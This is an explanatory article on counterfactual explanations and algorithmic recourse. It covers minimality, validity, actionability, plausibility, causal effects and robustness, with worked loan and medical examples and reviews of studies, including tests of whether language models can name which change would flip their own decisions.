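# Minimality and validity when an AI says which change would flip its decision

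## What does it mean to ask an AI which change would flip its decision?

A counterfactual explanation is a statement that a decision would have been different if the input had differed in a specified way. Researchers developed the idea for classifiers, programs that sort cases such as loan applications into categories. They have since applied it to large language models, which can write counterfactual explanations of their own decisions. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. A language model reads the record of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 mmHg and predicts a high risk of heart disease. The clinician asks what change to the record would have made the prediction low risk. The model answers that it would have predicted low risk at a pressure of 110 mmHg.

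Whether this is a good answer depends on where the model's output switches. Suppose someone ran the model on the same record many times, lowering only the blood pressure, and the output changed from high risk to low risk at 125. That point lies on the model's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one decision from inputs that get the other. The answer "110" is then valid, because the same model gives the changed record the other decision. It is not minimal, because lowering the blood pressure only to 125 would also have flipped the decision. The answer "130" would be a smaller change still, but it is invalid because the model still predicts high risk at 130.

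An invalid answer is worse than one that isn't minimal. "130" tells the clinician something false about the model, while "110" is true but imprecise. If lower pressure never raises the predicted risk, the switch could come anywhere between 135 and 110. "80" would also be true, but even less precise. Mayne and colleagues found that language models asked about their own decisions often achieve either validity or minimality at the expense of the other.

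### From the closest possible world to the closest input

The demand for a small change comes from philosophy. In a 1973 essay collected in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, David Lewis asks what makes a sentence of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" true. His answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. To judge the sentence, we look at worlds where A holds and that differ from ours only as much as A requires. For example, someone wondering what would have happened if he had let go of his pen should ignore worlds with a different law of gravity. In the simplest version, which Lewis credits to Robert Stalnaker, the sentence is true when C holds at the closest world where A does.

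Lewis thought this version too simple for two reasons, both of which also arise in machine learning. First, worlds can tie for closest. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and neither world is plainly closer to ours. Second, there may be no closest world. For any world where "I am over 7 feet tall" is true, there is a closer one where the speaker exceeds 7 feet by half as much.

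Philosophers disagree more deeply about what "close" means. Lewis first relied on an ordinary sense of overall similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) includes Kit Fine's well-known objection. "If Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust" sounds true, yet a world where the button malfunctions and nothing happens is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis responded in 1979 by ranking the respects of similarity that count. Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* offers counterexamples to that ranking, and Hajek (2025) would replace similarity entirely with conditional chances.

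The disagreement is easier to limit for a classifier, because its input is a list of values and researchers can choose how to measure the distance between two lists. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, moved from comparing possible worlds to comparing inputs. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. They define a counterfactual as a statement that the model would return a different score if certain variables took new values and all the others stayed the same. Many such statements are true of any one decision, and they write that the ideal one changes the values as little as possible.

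In symbols, let f be the model, x the original input, y′ the decision that the person did not get, and d a measure of distance. The minimal counterfactual is the input x′ that solves this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Validity is the condition on the right, and minimality means making the quantity on the left as small as that condition allows. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) credits this definition to Wachter and colleagues and notes that it is still popular in research.

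The 2017 paper used a slightly different formula, suited to the way engineers train neural networks. Where training would adjust the model's weights, the search keeps them fixed and adjusts the data to minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term penalises missing the target score, the second penalises moving away from the original, and λ sets how much the first counts relative to the second. When λ is small, staying near x and missing the target gives the lowest total. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. They also start from several random points, because this kind of search can settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

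Lewis's two difficulties also apply to changed inputs. First, several inputs can tie for the smallest distance, and each is then minimal. Second, if pressure is continuous and a model switches its decision only below 125, then 124.9 switches it, 124.99 also does and is closer, and so on, so no closest input exists. Restricting the inputs to a finite list of values removes this second problem.

### Why leave the model closed?

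Wachter and colleagues wanted an explanation that a member of the public could use, and they doubted that a description of the model's internals would ever be one. Modern networks have millions of interacting parameters. Even the toy network in their demonstration, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, had 941 weights. Other researchers had tried to explain a complex model by fitting a simple one that imitates it near the case in question, but the simple model may be arbitrarily bad elsewhere, and that limit is hard to explain to a lay reader. Companies also have reasons to resist disclosure, including trade secrets and other people's privacy.

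A counterfactual avoids all this because it describes how the decision depends on facts outside the model. The paper proposes three uses for the person affected: understanding the decision, contesting it, and learning what to change for next time. It was written with European data protection law in mind, though what explanation that law requires is a separate question.

Wachter and colleagues compare such a statement to a claim about someone's beliefs, of the form "if q were false, S would not believe p." Such a claim can be true even when the belief is silly, as in their example of a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. Similarly, "at 110 I would have said low risk" describes the model's output, and it can be true even if lowering this man's blood pressure to 110 would not protect his heart.

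### Measuring how far a change goes

The "smallest" change is undefined until someone chooses how to measure distance, and that choice can completely change the answer. Wachter and colleagues show this with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race. The network predicted a below-average result for one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. They looked for the smallest change that would produce an average prediction, using two distance measures on the same network and student. With squared distance on the raw numbers, the nearest solution raised the grade-point average to 8.4, far outside the expected range, and the exam score to only 20.6. This measure treats one grade point and one exam point as equal steps, although exam scores vary much more widely. The second measure divided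 each change by the typical spread of that feature in the data and added up the results. With it, the nearest solution left the grade-point average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

Mayne and colleagues use a simpler measure, Gower's distance, partly because language models can calculate it reliably. For each feature, take the size of the change and divide it by the feature's full range. Then average over all p features:

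d(x, x′) = (1/p) × Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / (maxₖ − minₖ)

A feature with only two values, such as sex in the heart disease data, contributes 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes. The statistician John Gower published the measure in 1971 as a coefficient of similarity, and the distance is one minus that coefficient. The distance runs from 0 for identical inputs to 1 for inputs at opposite extremes on every feature.

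One task in the study asks a model to predict from age and education whether a person earns more than $50,000. Ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years. Suppose the model predicts that a 30-year-old does not earn more than $50,000. Changing the age to 38 is a distance of (8/79)/2 = 0.051, and changing it to 54 is a distance of (24/79)/2 = 0.152. If 38 is the nearest change that flips the decision, then "54" is valid, and its excess distance, the amount by which a valid change goes further than the smallest one that would have worked, is 0.152 − 0.051 = 0.101.

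The "if" in that example applies to education as well as age. Education has 24 levels in this dataset, so one step up counts as a change of (1/23)/2 = 0.022 and two steps count as 0.043, which is less than the eight-year change in age. If two more levels of education had flipped the decision, 38 would not have been minimal. A change is minimal only by a stated measure. Under this one, the step from a regular high school diploma to an equivalency certificate counts the same as the step from an associate's degree to a bachelor's, though the two changes need not be equally large in a person's life.

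Minimality is much harder to check than validity. Testing whether a proposed change works takes one run of the model on the changed input, but showing that no smaller change works requires the model's decision on every closer input. Mayne and colleagues made this feasible by using small, complete datasets. They collected the model's decision for every combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, or 1,920 possible people. No such list exists for free text, which is why few studies have measured minimality there. Excess distance is also limited because it scores only valid answers. An answer that stops just short of the boundary and one that misses it by a long way both count as invalid.

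### Who writes the explanation, and how to test it

People get counterfactual explanations in three ways, which differ in how the explanation is connected to the model. One way is to use a search algorithm that queries a fixed model, as in the 2017 proposal. For text, the algorithm might swap "terrible" for "great" in a film review and check whether the model's classification changes. It keeps trying changes until the output flips, so the search includes the test of validity.

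Another way to find a change that flips the decision is to have a second language model rewrite the input. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, are sceptical of this method because developers may train the second model on counterfactuals that people wrote and use the deciding model only to filter the results. People have no insight into the deciding model, so there is little reason to expect their examples to represent how it decides.

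Madsen and colleagues instead had the deciding model write the explanation, called a self-generated counterfactual. In their illustration, Llama 2 reads a résumé and answers "no" to whether the candidate suits a senior software engineering post. When asked for an edit of five words or fewer that would make it answer "yes", it changes a bachelor's degree in biology to one in computer science. Because the same weights produce both the decision and the edit, the model could in principle draw on its own workings to write the edit. It might also succeed without doing so, by imitating human judgement well enough in both tasks that the edit and the decision agree. But writing the edit doesn't require the model to check its actual decision on the new résumé, so its claim about what it would decide can be wrong.

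Someone therefore has to run the check afterwards in a fresh context, without the earlier conversation. This check is the re-test. In the original conversation, the model has just read a request for a résumé that would get a "yes", and it may say "yes" because of that request, whatever the résumé contains. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured the effect of the earlier conversation. When Llama 3.3 70B predicted incomes from census descriptions, 67% of its counterfactuals flipped the decision without that conversation and 99% with it. Keeping the conversation can also lower the figure, which fell from 90% to 77% for the same model on a set of yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and medical treatment. Only the figure from the fresh context, called the flip rate, describes how the model would treat a new person with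 the changed facts.

Madsen and colleagues call an explanation that passes this test faithful, but "valid" is the safer word. A model could easily pass by replacing the whole résumé with an ideal engineer's, and the employer would learn almost nothing about why the first candidate was rejected.

### When the smallest change is the one to ask for

The main argument for minimality applies when the question concerns one decision. A small valid edit leaves most of the case unchanged, so whatever did change must matter to the outcome. If altering one line of the biology graduate's résumé reverses the refusal, we learn more about the refusal than if twenty lines were altered, since any of the twenty might have reversed it.

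Someone who wants to know which patients a model generally rates as low risk needs examples from across the low-risk region, because points near the boundary beside one 60-year-old would represent it poorly. "What would have to be different?" can be read as a request for this general description or for the smallest change that would flip one patient's rating. A language model that responds by describing a typical low-risk patient may have answered the broader question, so a clinician who wants the smallest change should ask for it explicitly.

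Even for a single decision, the nearest change may be the wrong one to give, because it may involve something the person cannot alter. This is the problem of actionability. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals in such cases. They have another reason not to rely on just one. In their law school data, the counterfactuals for some Black students changed the student's race as well as the exam score, which showed that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but this does not show that race played no part in their predictions. A minimal counterfactual identifies only one set of changes that would have been enough, so the features it leaves unchanged may matter too.

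## What makes a suggested change useful to the person who receives it?

A change can be valid and minimal but still not help the person who receives it. Suppose a lender's model scores loan applications on four features. It adds one point for each £1,000 of income, one for each year of age and two for each year in the current job, and subtracts one for each £1,000 of debt. An application needs 56 points to be approved. A 24-year-old applicant earns £30,000, owes £20,000 and has spent two years in her job, so she scores 30 + 24 + 4 − 20 = 38 points. The model refuses her because she is 18 points short.

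Suppose the lender looks for the nearest valid change by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread among applicants (£6,000 for income, £5,000 for debt, eight years for age and five years for time in the job). The distance is the square root of the sum of the squares. The nearest change that earns 18 points then alters all four features, with £2,880 more income, £2,000 less debt, 5.12 more years of age and four more years in the job, for a distance of 1.2. This is useless as advice because it requires the applicant to be about five years older.

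A sparse change, meaning one that alters few features, is easier to understand. If the lender allows only one feature to change, the nearest valid change is nine more years in the job, at a distance of 9/5 = 1.8. That would give her 11 years in the job at the age of 24, so it fails the test of plausibility, which requires the changed record to look like a case that could occur. The next candidate is being 18 years older. A 42-year-old with her finances is plausible, but she can't make herself older, so the change fails the test of actionability. The next is £18,000 more income. If she gets the money by moving to a new employer, her two years in the job drop to zero, she loses four points and the model refuses her again with a score of 52. Paying off £18,000 of debt works because it affects none of the other features.

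| Requirement added | Nearest valid change that remains | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four features change | 1.20 |
| Only one feature changes | Nine more years in the job | 1.80 |
| The result is plausible | 18 more years of age | 2.25 |
| The applicant can do it | £18,000 more income | 3.00 |
| No side effects on other features | £18,000 less debt | 3.60 |

### Why the distance never falls

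Adding a constraint could not have reduced the distances in the table. A constraint only removes inputs from the set that gets the other decision, so the nearest remaining input was already available before. The shortest valid change therefore gets longer, or stays the same if the old one satisfies the new constraint.

Many methods use a penalty instead. They minimise d(x, x′) + λr(x′), where r grows as the change becomes less desirable and λ sets the weight given to r. For sparsity, r can be the number of features that change. With λ = 0.4, the four-feature change above scores 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 and the nine years in the job score 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, so the one-feature change is chosen. A penalty excludes no member of S, but the chosen change still comes from S and so cannot be nearer than the nearest member of S. A small enough distance can outweigh a penalty. That is reasonable for sparsity,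 where two small changes may be easier than one large one. It makes less sense for actionability, because nobody can become younger, however small the distance.

The argument assumes that the model and the measure of distance stay fixed. Some of the more interesting methods change one or the other.

### Changes that a person can make, and proof that there are none

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat actionability as a hard constraint. They define recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model, and they compute it for models that, like this lender's, add up weighted features. For each feature the person can alter, they list the permitted changes, such as income rises of £1,000 or £2,000, and assign each a cost. Age has no permitted changes, and a doctorate can be gained but not lost. They then solve an integer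 program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, to choose at most one change per feature so that the score reaches the threshold at the lowest total cost. In their experiments, standard software took less than a tenth of a second either to find the lowest-cost change or to prove that none existed.

An actionable change can still be very hard to make. Ustun and colleagues measured difficulty by how many percentiles of the population a person must move on the feature that changes most. They trained one credit model on applicants of all ages and another without anyone under 35, and set both to approve a tenth of applicants. The median young adult had to move 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second.

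Sometimes there is no recourse. Suppose our applicant can raise her income by at most £10,000 and pay off at most £6,000 of debt, with the other two features fixed. She can then gain at most 16 points, but she needs 18. Adding the two limits together therefore contradicts the requirement, which proves that she has no recourse. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, the inequalities can be combined into a contradiction of this kind.

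However, the verdict depends on the limits. If income had no upper bound, a large enough rise would make up any shortfall, and this model would nominally give everyone recourse. Ustun and colleagues therefore recommend loose limits, so that an audit does not declare recourse impossible just because they were too tight. The cost figures then show who would have to make drastic changes.

Adding up inequalities is not enough for a neural network, so Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, list every combination of features that a person can reach and run the model on each. In steps of £1,000, our applicant can reach 11 × 7 = 77 combinations, including her present one. She has recourse if the model approves any of them, and provably has none if it refuses all 77. If the list is incomplete and contains only refusals, the method abstains. Most methods for finding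 counterfactuals cannot prove that a person has no recourse, because their search may have missed a combination that the model would approve.

Kothari and colleagues show how an accurate model can permanently deny people loans. In their constructed example, a lender knows only whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Neither answer can change from yes to no. The most accurate model refuses all 42 people for whom both answers are yes, although 15 of them would have repaid, and none of the 42 can ever do anything to change the decision.

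Such an audit is better at finding harm than at ruling it out. It normally uses limits that apply to everybody, such as the fact that nobody gets younger. Someone who has no recourse under those limits has none in practice, but someone who appears to have recourse may face tighter limits that rule it out. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) extend the audit from recorded people to whole ranges of possible people, though only for linear models. Their method uses Farkas' lemma to find groups in which nobody has recourse, including groups with no members in the data. They cite a British model for allocating livers that excluded all young patients from a transplant, however ill they were.

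### Plausible destinations and plausible routes

Plausibility is harder to define than actionability, because someone has to decide which cases could occur. One approach, taken by Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) in *FACE*, is to require that the changed record resemble many real ones, partly because classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse. They also want a plausible route from the original record to the changed one. In their example, a lender tells a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double his salary, when he may first need new skills.

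FACE turns the training data into a network in which each recorded case is a point and links join cases that are close together. Each link's weight is its length multiplied by a factor that rises as the data get sparser. In the experiments, this factor is −log(p), where p is the estimated density at the link's midpoint, so a link through a region with density 0.05 has more than four times the weight of an equally long link at 0.5. The user can delete links that represent impossible moves. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight to a case that has the desired decision, enough similar cases around it and high enough model confidence.

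The destination is always a real case, so it is plausible. But the steps along the route are usually different people, so the route shows that the intermediate situations exist, not that anyone has moved from one to the next. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits, where a zero gradually became an eight. Those tests don't show how well it would advise a borrower. The method is also hard to scale. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used an implementation whose memory needs grow with the square of the number of cases, and had to work from a sample of the data.

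The other approach is to write rules. Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, did this for a network that uses five features to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Age and sex stay fixed, education moves one level at a time, occupation follows a list of permitted moves, and weekly hours change by at most ten. The program starts with changes to one feature and tries larger combinations only if those fail.

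Under these rules, PACE found a change that flipped the prediction for 24% of 1,000 people. DiCE, a widely used method that did not have the rules, found one for 74%, but only about 4% of its suggestions obeyed them. All of PACE's suggestions did, by design. When Iakovets and colleagues gave random search the same set of permitted changes, it did exactly as well as PACE, so PACE's advantage came from the rules rather than its search method. They then allowed moves of several steps in education, occupation and hours. The average number of permitted combinations rose from 57 to 925, and the share of people with a successful change rose from 24% to 83%. Many of the people who seemed to have no recourse therefore needed a change of more than one step.

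PACE's suggestions also changed fewer features on average than DiCE's, 1.24 against 1.95. This doesn't contradict the argument about distance, because each average covers only the suggestions a method produced, and PACE produced them for far fewer people. A suggestion can also follow every rule and still not be sensible. The published rules let education go down as well as up, so the program may suggest that someone with a master's degree should have only a bachelor's.

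### Offering several changes

Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several changes, which helps because no lender knows everything about an applicant's circumstances. It also gives whoever selects the explanation less discretion. The suggestions should differ enough to give the applicant a real choice, a requirement called diversity. Earning £18,000 more and earning £19,000 more, for example, are nearly the same suggestion.

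Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE to build this in. It searches for k changed inputs c₁, …, cₖ together by minimising

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K)

The first two terms serve the same purposes as in Wachter and colleagues' formula, and the third rewards diversity. K is a table of similarities between suggestions, with entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and det(K) is its determinant. For two suggestions with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is zero if they are identical and approaches one as the distance between them grows. With the distance used for our applicant, the determinant is 0.27 for the two income rises above and 0.97 for an £18,000 rise paired with an £18,000 debt repayment. Sparsity is hard to include in this kind of search, so DiCE handles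 it afterwards by undoing small numerical changes for as long as the decision stays flipped.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets about income, lending and bail. DiCE produced up to ten distinct suggestions per case, nearly all of them valid, whereas repeating an ordinary search from random starting points often gave duplicates. DiCE's suggestions were farther from the original case, because suggestions that must differ from one another cannot all be close to it.

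Diverse suggestions can still be unusable. For a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, one of the four suggestions for earning more than $50,000 was to be a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. DiCE can hold such features fixed, but only if a user specifies them in advance.

### What else changes when a person acts

A counterfactual explanation compares two records, but a person who acts on it changes a feature in the world, and other features may change as a result. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that the nearest counterfactual can therefore be poor advice. In their example, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved. The nearest counterfactual adds $5,000 to savings. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 rise also adds $3,000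 to savings, which is exactly enough for approval ($85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000). By the paper's measure, which scales each change by the feature's range, the $10,000 rise is about half as large a change as the $5,000 in extra savings, even though the resulting record is further from the original.

Their method needs a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each feature depends on the others and on factors particular to the person. It works in three steps:

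1. Use the present record to calculate the person's particular factors.
2. Set the features that the person acts on to their new values.
3. Recalculate every feature that depends on them, and run the decision model on the result.

The search then minimises the effort the actions require and adds nothing for their knock-on changes. Suppose our applicant gets a rise from her current employer and puts a fifth of it towards her debt. Each extra £1,000 is now worth 1.2 points, so she needs £15,000 instead of £18,000. Knock-on changes can also make a suggestion fail, as they did with the move to a new employer. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the features named in a counterfactual produces the record it describes only if those features affect no others.

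For 50 people whom a model had rated as credit risks, they found that following advice from the older approach took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures assume that their causal model, whose equations they fitted with simple regressions, is right. The main obstacle in practice is getting a causal model that is right. Tabei (2026) points out in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* that causal methods need at least a known map of which features affect which, and often there isn't one.

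Even with a correct causal model, we still have to decide what counts as cost. If our applicant stays in her job, she gains three points a year, two for the job and one for her age, and after six years the model approves her. If we count only the change in years in the job, waiting has a cost of 6/5 = 1.2. That is less than any other single action here, but waiting is useless to someone who needs the loan now. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, argues that the cost of a change is subjective and that recourse methods should take account of how long actions take to work.

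### Changing the model instead

All these methods take the decision model as given, but the lender could also change the model to give more weight to things people can change. Ustun and colleagues found that some people in a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers had no recourse because the model used whether they had ever defaulted. A lender could instead use whether they had defaulted recently, which can improve with time.

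*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) builds this aim into the training of a neural network. In each round, the procedure generates counterfactuals for some training cases, compares them with real cases that have the desired outcome, and adjusts the network to make the two more alike. It ignores any mismatch in a feature that nobody can change, such as age. The network then has to rely more on the other features and tends to become less sensitive to age. The procedure also trains the network on unfinished counterfactuals from the same search, which makes the network harder to fool with tiny changes.

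Across nine datasets, four of them artificial, the distance to a valid counterfactual with some features fixed fell by 18% on average. Results ranged from a 66% fall on one set of credit data to an 18% rise on another and a 35% rise on images of digits. The search also succeeded less often, averaging 83% against 89% for ordinary training, and on census income data its success rate fell from 99% to 70%. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute such losses to the removal of nearby but implausible counterfactuals, and argue that longer searches can reverse some of the losses. A harder problem is that the lender must name the features to protect, and other features can act as proxies for them. If our lender protected only age, years in the job would still carry much of the same information.

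## Why does a smaller change risk not working?

A valid change must cross the decision boundary, and a minimal one must go no further than that. Anyone who knows exactly where the boundary lies can do both by naming the first point beyond it. For example, the lender's model refuses our 24-year-old applicant on £30,000 but would approve her on £48,000 if nothing else changed. Someone with the scoring formula can calculate that £48,000 is the lowest income that would get her approved, and tell her so.

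An adviser who knows the formula only roughly has to guess how much his client must earn. If he guesses too low, the advice fails, and if he guesses too high, she has to earn more than she needed to. Adding a safety margin makes failure less likely, but if his guess was already high enough, the margin only makes the target harder to reach.

### What a safety margin costs

A simple model with one feature and invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the adviser's estimate of the boundary has a normally distributed error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. He proposes a point that is m beyond his estimate. The proposal is valid unless the estimate was more than m too low, so the chance of validity is Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The average excess distance of the valid proposals is

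m + s × φ(m/s)/Φ(m/s)

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The second term appears because the proposals that fail are the ones with the lowest estimates, so the estimates behind the valid ones are too high on average.

| Margin m | Share valid | Average excess of valid proposals | Excess if s = £4,000 | What it means for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −s | 16% | 0.53s | £2,100 | An easy target, but the model will probably refuse her again |
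| 0 | 50% | 0.80s | £3,200 | Even odds |
| s | 84% | 1.29s | £5,150 | Usually works, but fails about one time in six |
| 2s | 98% | 2.06s | £8,220 | Almost always works, but asks for far more than she needs |

An adviser who reports his best estimate without a margin is therefore wrong half the time. Each gain in reliability requires a larger increase in the margin than the last. If s is £4,000, raising validity from 50% to 51% takes about £100 of extra margin, while raising it from 98% to 99% takes about £1,090. The right margin depends on how serious failure would be. An applicant who would spend two years reaching the target may want the largest margin in the table, while someone who only wants to understand the refusal may prefer a smaller one.

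Knowing the boundary more precisely improves both measures. If the adviser halves s to £2,000 and keeps the margin at £4,000, validity rises from 84% to 98% and the average excess falls from £5,150 to £4,110.

Mayne and colleagues found that language models' counterfactuals are less often valid when people ask for small changes. That is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, since a language model may write a counterfactual without estimating where its own decision boundary is.

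### Finding the boundary with queries

An adviser who can query the lender's model can search for the boundary, the income at which its decision changes. Suppose he knows that the model refuses the applicant on £30,000 and approves her on £62,000. He tries the midpoint, £46,000, and the model refuses, so the boundary must lie between £46,000 and £62,000. He then tries £54,000, £50,000 and £48,000, which the model approves, and £47,000, which it refuses. After these five queries the range is £1,000 wide, and the model has already approved her at its upper end, £48,000.

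This method, called bisection, halves the uncertainty with each query. It is sure to find the nearest change along a line only if the decision changes just once on that line. If the model also approved incomes between £40,000 and £43,000, the refusal at £46,000 would send the search upwards. The adviser would still arrive at £48,000, which is valid, but miss the smaller change.

Having many features also means having many directions to search. Even if ten features could each only rise or fall by the same amount or stay the same, there would be 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 directions to try. For a model that adds up weighted features, the weights show which direction reaches the decision boundary in the shortest distance. A neural network's boundary can bend, so there may be no such shortcut.

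Free text is harder still because there is no natural scale between one résumé and another. If each word in a 300-word résumé has 10,000 possible replacements, there are 3 million ways to change one word and about 4.5 trillion ways to change two. Some methods for language models re-test edits as they search and keep the smallest one they find that flips the decision, which may not be the smallest that exists.

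### How the penalty weight can make a change fail

Wachter and colleagues minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where the weight λ sets how much missing the target counts relative to distance. Because of this weighting, the search can produce a change that doesn't flip the decision, even with complete access to the model.

Suppose only our applicant's income can change, by δ thousand pounds, and the distance is δ². She is 18 points short and each £1,000 adds one point, so the search minimises λ(18 − δ)² + δ². The minimum is at δ = 18λ/(1 + λ). The rise is £9,000 when λ is 1, £16,200 when it is 9 and £17,820 when it is 99, all of which are too small. A larger λ brings the rise closer to £18,000, but no finite value reaches it. One solution is to set the target slightly past the boundary. With a target gain of 19 points, any λ of at least 18 produces a large enough rise.

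With a neural network, the search can also miss the smallest change. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained networks in which a slight change to the starting record led the same search to a much nearer counterfactual. So even full access to a model doesn't guarantee that a search will find the smallest change.

### Randomness in the person and in the model

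People may not carry out a recommendation exactly. Someone who aims for a $500 rise might get $505 or $499.95. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) models these deviations as normally distributed noise. For a linear model, the chance of failure is 1 − Φ(m/σ), where m is now the distance from the recommended point to the boundary and σ is the spread of the noise. A recommendation exactly on the boundary fails half the time, as in the table above.

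A method called PROBE lets the user choose an acceptable failure rate, then looks for a small change that meets it. On census income data with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, ordinary counterfactuals had an average size of 0.62 and failed 46% of the time under this noise. With the limit set at 35%, PROBE's suggestions had an average size of 1.56 and failed 34% of the time. A method that guards against the worst case suggested changes with an average size of 3.56, which never failed.

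Language models usually choose words partly by chance, so the same résumé can get a "yes" on one run and a "no" on the next if it is near the decision boundary. A change that leads to approval in 60% of runs has a 60% chance of passing a single re-test, so one success is weak evidence that it is reliable. One unlucky answer also sends a bisection search into the wrong half of the range, and later queries never correct the mistake. Repeating each query helps, but someone must then decide what share of runs has to flip for the change to count as valid. If larger changes make approval steadily more likely, a stricter standard requires a larger change.

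### When the lender retrains the model

Following advice can take months, and the lender may replace the model in the meantime. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, measured how often advice survives this. They generated changes for one model and tested them on a second model, which they had trained on corrected, later or geographically different data. They compared ordinary counterfactuals with those from their own method, ROAR, which aims for robust recourse, meaning advice that stays valid when the model changes. These are their results for logistic regression:

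| What changed in the data | Ordinary counterfactuals: cost | Still valid | ROAR: cost | Still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections to credit records | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Later years of business loans | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Students from another school | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |

Nearly all the ordinary counterfactuals had worked on the original model. In the business loan data, ROAR suggested smaller changes than the ordinary search did. But the ordinary search had missed some smaller changes, so this doesn't show that robustness there required no increase in size. The integer program of Ustun and colleagues found changes with an average size of 1.50, and only 16% of those still worked after the model changed.

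ROAR alternates between two steps. It finds the shift in the model's weights, within a set limit, that most weakens the current proposal, then adjusts the proposal to work better under that shift. Suppose retraining could cut the points our applicant gets for each £1,000 of income from 1 to 0.9. She would then need an income of £53,333 instead of £48,000, so a proposal that is safe against this shift has to specify the higher figure.

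Part of the effort that ROAR's changes require comes from its search method, which adjusts the answer gradually and can stop before reaching the best one. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change*, showed how to find the best answer for linear models when the total change in the weights is limited. The most damaging shift then puts the whole change on a single weight, either up or down. With d features there are only 2d such shifts, so their algorithm solves one manageable problem for each and keeps the best result. They compared methods using a score that combines the effort of the change with a penalty for missing the target, so lower is better. On two sets of lending data, ROAR's score was between 21% and 2,500% above the optimum, with the largest percentage gaps where the optimal score was close to zero.

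A better search cannot entirely remove the extra change that higher validity requires. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports that the required change can grow sharply as validity approaches 100%, as it also does in the margin model.

### Many models fit the same data

The lender's model could have been different even without new data. Many models may predict repayment almost equally well yet disagree about particular applicants, a situation called model multiplicity. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for changes that work on all such models. For linear models, they approximate the set of near-best models and require the changed record x to satisfy

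θᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ t

Here θᵀx is the best model's score, t is the threshold, ε is how much worse than the best model another model may be on the training objective, and H describes how quickly that objective worsens as the weights change. The square root is a safety margin calculated from the data. It grows with ε and is larger for records whose scores depend on weights that the data leave uncertain. Turbal and colleagues prove that the shortest change that meets this condition gets strictly longer as ε increases, except in trivial cases.

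On a set of credit data with neural networks, an earlier method called T:Rex suggested changes with an average distance of 2.77, and none of them worked on every model in a group of slightly altered models. ElliCE's suggestions had an average distance of 5.06, and all of them worked on every model in the group.

A change is also more likely to work if it keeps the case similar to real ones. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, found that such changes are more likely to flip the decision across equally good models than changes chosen to alter few features, although they must be larger under any one model.

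Ganesh and colleagues argue that this kind of safety has a social downside, because robust advice moves people towards regions where favourable outcomes dominate the data, and these regions mostly reflect how the majority behaves. A self-taught job applicant, for example, might have to get a formal degree. Across 36 datasets, they generally found that the more often advice still worked after a model update, the larger the gap between groups in the burden of refusals and the effort needed to reverse them.

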